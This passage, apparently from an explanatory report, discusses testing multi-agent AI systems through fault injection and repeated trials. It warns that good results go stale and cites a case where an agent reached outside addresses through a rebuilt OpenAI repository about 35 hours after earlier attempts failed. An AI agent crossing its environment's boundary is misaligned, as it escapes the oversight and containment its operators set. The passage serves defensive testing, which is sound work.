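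Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in the configuration the organisation will use. They suggest introducing faults such as a missing subagent, a delayed response or a corrupted result, to see whether the system stops the problem from spreading. Each test needs repeating several times because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. They also warn that test environments simplify the real one, and that agents and links may change after deployment. Testing can show that a path across the boundary exists, but it can't rule one out.

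A good test result can also become outdated quickly. On 6 July, soon after OpenAI rebuilt its repository, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but an agent succeeded about 35 hours later. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap, and it is developing tools that use its own models to test its research environments regularly. An operator should date each test, record the model, tools, permissions and safeguards in use, and repeat the test when any of these changes.
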